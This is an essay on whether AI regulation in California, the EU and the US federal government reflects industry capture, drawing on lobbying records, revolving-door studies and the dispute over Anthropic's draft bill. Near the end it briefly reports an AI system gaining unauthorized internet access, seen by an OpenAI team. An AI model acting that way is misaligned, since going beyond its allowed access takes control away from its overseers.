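California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks much like those Anthropic and OpenAI had already written. The text of the law would look the same whether lawmakers learned from the people who knew most about the subject or companies persuaded them to require only what the companies already did.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often claim capture on weak evidence. They compare this to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The argument makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him.

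One example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to favor the railroads more as it aged and to shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

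Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the full definition. To prove capture, a researcher therefore has to show:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute;
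2. that the rule moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about.

The public interest is hard to define, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the laws that elected politicians have passed. He also treats capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces a rule's value but still leaves the public better off than without it, while strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule or a completely different one.

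### A test case from California

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The final law dropped this requirement, and the three-part standard can help show whether regulatory capture was the reason.

Carpenter's way of finding the public interest is hard to apply here because companies may have influenced the law itself. But *Trust but Verify* describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that public bodies can verify. Audits would serve that purpose, so removing them made the law less able to achieve it. Illinois has since required such audits, so at least one legislature thinks they are practical.

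There are innocent explanations too. In 2025 few firms could audit a frontier model, and there was no accepted standard for doing it. Governor Newsom had also vetoed the previous year's bill, which included audits, so the sponsors may have dropped the audits to get his signature.

The evidence of industry action is the weakest part of the case for capture. Technology trade groups opposed SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. This shows that some companies wanted less regulation, but not that they asked for this particular cut or that lawmakers made it for them. Dated drafts, letters and records of meetings could show whether either happened. Without them, capture is plausible but unproven, and a single deletion couldn't meet the "consistently or repeatedly" part of the definition. At worst this would be weak capture, because the law still created duties that developers didn't have before.

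### What experts and lobbying records show

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals too much at the expense of others. They most often named these channels of influence:

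| Channel | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people they look up to | 7 |
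| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These numbers show which channels experts think of, not how often companies use them or how well they work. Outsiders can easily notice a lobbying campaign but not a test result that a company withheld, so information management may be more common than its fourth place suggests. With only 17 interviews, the gap between nine mentions and seven is two people. The study is most useful as a list of channels to look for.

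Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major global AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the techniques resemble those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The findings depend on what journalists chose to cover, and news articles record attempts at influence more reliably than the effects of those attempts.

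Lobbying documents are better evidence of intent. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper to EU officials, which *TIME* obtained the following year, that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't classify them as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views. Its intent and actions are clear, and the outcome matched its wishes, but others had made the same argument, and lawmakers may have found it convincing on its merits.

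Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained about unequal access in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). Officials held separate workshops for model developers, while most other participants could do little in meetings except type questions and vote for other people's. During the drafting, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks every signatory had to assess to an optional list.

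It made sense to meet the developers separately, because they know how their tests work and would have to carry out the Code. Some of them still criticized the result. When Meta refused to sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Companies have reason to complain about almost any rule, so these statements don't disprove capture. However, the final Code kept outside evaluation and incident reporting, which a fully captured process would probably have removed.

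In July 2024, Anthropic asked California lawmakers to change SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Its requests included dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers made many of these changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had argued that officials didn't yet know enough to prescribe safety practices in detail, which was reasonable but also served its interests as a developer.

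Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The fund argued that conflicting state laws would slow American AI and help China. Its campaign is evidence that it intended to influence AI policy, but not that it caused Governor Hochul to bring New York's law closer to California's, which could also have been done to simplify compliance.

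It is hard to explain why an agency made a single decision, but studies of many rules can partly avoid this problem. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that businesses asked for, but not in the direction that other groups asked for. This pattern doesn't prove capture, because businesses may have sent better evidence.

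Some people doubt that AI companies are the main source of regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades large technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups whose income AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. Doctors' groups could, for example, persuade the regulator to be too strict about a useful medical AI program, and a study of only AI companies' influence would miss this.

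### Shared outlook and shared expertise

Officials can serve an industry without anyone lobbying them. James Kwak's "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis," a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, describes three ways this happens. Regulators may favor the views of people they consider part of their own group, people with higher status, or people they know socially. This matters most when a problem is so complex that officials can't easily tell which side is right, as is common with frontier AI. A government tester who studied with a developer's engineers and hopes to be as good as they are might accept an explanation from them that would sound weak from a stranger.

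After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to disagree with their own colleagues. This fits Kwak's account. But Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when people look for mistakes, and he did not compare these supervisors with others who had kept their distance from the banks.

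Cultural capture is especially hard to prove because an official persuaded by an argument and one impressed by the speaker will give the same reasons. An experiment could separate the two by giving officials the same technical argument, attributed to a famous laboratory for some and to an unknown one for others.

Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond Regulatory Capture* (2018) gives a more hopeful account of close contact between regulators and industry, based on cybersecurity rules for the North American electric grid. The industry-led North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. Neither side knew enough at first about protecting a power grid from hackers, and they built that expertise together as they wrote and revised the standards. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue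 that the usual theory of capture, which makes this arrangement seem prone to capture, wrongly assumes that the industry already has the expertise the regulator needs.

The early standards had a serious weakness because they let companies decide which of their own facilities were critical. In 2009, NERC reported that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified even one. Companies could therefore avoid the rules until regulators noticed the gap and replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria in later versions. Knowledge spread and practices changed, but successful attacks are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the grid became safer.

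AI regulators face a similar problem with SB 53, which lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Experience with regulating the electric grid suggests that such a rule can be a sensible start if officials collect enough information to see how companies use that freedom and have the power to limit it.

### Staff who change sides

Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* changed jobs. Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser who had earlier worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, went to OpenAI. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. These moves alone are not evidence of bias.

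People have also moved between developers and government evaluators. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the same institute. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Without such hires, both bodies would have understood frontier models less well. But these are only the prominent cases, and they don't show whether testers who expect to join a developer go easier on it.

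Economists have better data on banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared how federal and state supervisors rated the same banks, which was possible because the two take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks in states with more lenient supervisors failed more often. The paper found no support for the idea that future jobs in banking explained the leniency. Concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources explained it better.

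*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) traced the careers of bank supervisors. More of them left for banks when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. Banks apparently wanted people who understood the rules the banks were struggling with. This is reassuring about enforcement, but it gives officials a reason to make rules complicated, because complicated rules make their expertise more valuable.

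Evidence from other agencies is mixed. A study of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, covering 284 cases, found that those who later joined law firms defending such cases had generally enforced the law more aggressively, but it found signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

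*Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, also gives reason to worry. US officials who earn above a certain salary face limits on what they can do after leaving government. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with well-paid industries, about a third of regulators seemed to keep their salaries just below that level, giving up roughly 5% of their potential pay. Those regulators issued fewer and less costly rules.

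The effect of hoping for a job at a developer probably depends on how an official can impress a future employer. A government tester impresses developers by finding difficult flaws, so this hope may make the tester work harder. An official who decides whether to fine a developer might impress it more by being reasonable. Also, because there are very few frontier developers, an official who offends one of them loses a large part of the market for their skills.

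### Political control of CAISSI

Officials hired a director for CAISI, the US government evaluator, in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. A request that staff report informally to a White House office, described in an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November, added to doubts about the center's independence.

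An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official cited problems with coordination.

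Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could change or soften the center's findings to defer to technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since an agency can gain influence within government while losing the freedom to publish its findings.

None of this proves industry capture. Political control means that elected leaders or their staff decide what an agency does, and they are entitled to set its priorities. They may also use that control against a company. The same administration banned exports of an Anthropic model and asked developers to keep new models from British testers. Proving that industry had captured the center would require evidence that companies wanted the reports suppressed and acted to make that happen. OpenAI, for one, had publicly called for more money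 and support for the center.

Industry influence and political control can overlap if companies influence the White House and the White House then directs the center. If only reports that embarrass favored companies go missing, industry influence becomes more likely, whereas missing reports that contradict the president's policies suggest political control. Outsiders can't tell which reports are missing because the center publishes nothing.

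The remedies also differ, because rules on conflicts of interest can reduce a company's influence over officials but won't stop a president from replacing them. A law that requires the center to publish its methods and results, with only dangerous details removed, would help against both problems.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposal

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Registered outside evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The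 bill would also override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than under current law. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had openly supported since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company soon promised to revise it. According to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it and that his staff had gone further than intended.

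By then Amodei had made a stronger proposal of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, with access similar to an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. These include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one.
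- The government would help control the overall pace of progress. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that it could block training or release.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that evaluations and audits are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but the many businesses building small custom models can't. If compliance costs $10 million a year, for example, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but all of it for a startup earning $10 million.

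A law that exempts small developers may still come to cover many of them as computing gets cheaper. Sacks had already objected that the October draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of California's threshold. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a training run that costs $50 million now will cost about $8 million in five years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Sacks fears that the rules would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

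Anthropic's commercial position adds to the suspicion of regulatory capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A rule that delays every frontier developer equally could help the leader stay ahead.

The best argument for Amodei is that a company that waits 90 days while its rivals don't loses customers and does little to make the world safer, so even a company that sincerely wants to slow down needs a law that binds the others too. His most burdensome proposals would also fall mainly on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Startups that build small products on existing models don't train frontier models, so waiting periods and limits on self-improving AI would hardly affect them directly. Anthropic has also accepted some burdens already, by letting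 evaluators work inside the company and by delaying the early training of its next model by six weeks.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead, so that developers pay for the harm their products cause. This costs careful startups less, and it doesn't require officials to know how to test a model. But it works poorly if the company can't afford to pay for the harm, or if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Sacks isn't neutral either, because as a venture capitalist he has professional ties to the kind of companies that Amodei's critics want to protect.

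Sacks's charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Anthropic has tried to influence the law and could benefit from some versions of it. But Congress hasn't passed anything, so no rule has moved away from the public interest. Like Olney's letter, the charge is a prediction. Lawmakers could test it by asking whether small developers would pay more than their risks justify, and whether Anthropic would still support the plan with a higher threshold and without the provisions that override state laws.

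Sacks thinks Anthropic wants a strict law that keeps competitors out, while the safety advocates thought its October draft was too weak to restrain anyone. A single bill could have both faults if it made small companies do costly paperwork but left large ones free to release dangerous models.

### Safeguards and how well they work

*Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance look for expertise, and that the dominant companies supplying it have their own interests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, supervising developers closely and urgently building up regulators' capacity. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government. Evidence from other industries supports building this capacity and expertise. State bank supervisors were more lenient partly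 because they had limited resources, and regulators of the electric grid could tighten weak standards once they understood them. But governments pay much less than AI developers, so they may keep losing the people they train.

If a regulator publishes its reasons for changing a rule, outsiders can compare them with the evidence and with what companies asked for. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The public learned this only afterwards, because such findings are confidential. Publishing them earlier might have pressured the bank and its supervisors, but it might also have started a run. Written reasons can also be a formality, since agencies write them partly with judges in mind.

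Electricity regulation offers some support for Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of a third party that sees what the regulator sees. Many US states have an official consumer advocate who takes part in setting electricity prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in those states allowed utilities lower profits. However, states that create an advocate may already be tougher on utilities.

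*Rotation.* The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every plant and generally limits each to seven years there, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Amodei's embedded evaluators would need a similar rule, probably with a shorter limit. They could notice early warnings that never reach a formal report, such as the unauthorized internet access that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026. But they would spend every day with the people they are supposed to criticize, which is how Kwak expects cultural capture to develop. One solution, suggested by the bank study, is to have two bodies take turns examining the same developer. If one keeps reaching milder conclusions, the difference will be visible.

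Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do for a company after leaving government. When Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up Britain's AI testing institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, the appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. The study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggests that officials take such limits seriously, since many accept lower pay to avoid them. This also shows that a rule tied to salary can easily miss the people it is meant for. A long ban on all industry work would discourage the experts governments most need to hire. A narrower rule could stop testers from joining a developer for a year after they last examined its models, but leave them free to work for anyone else.
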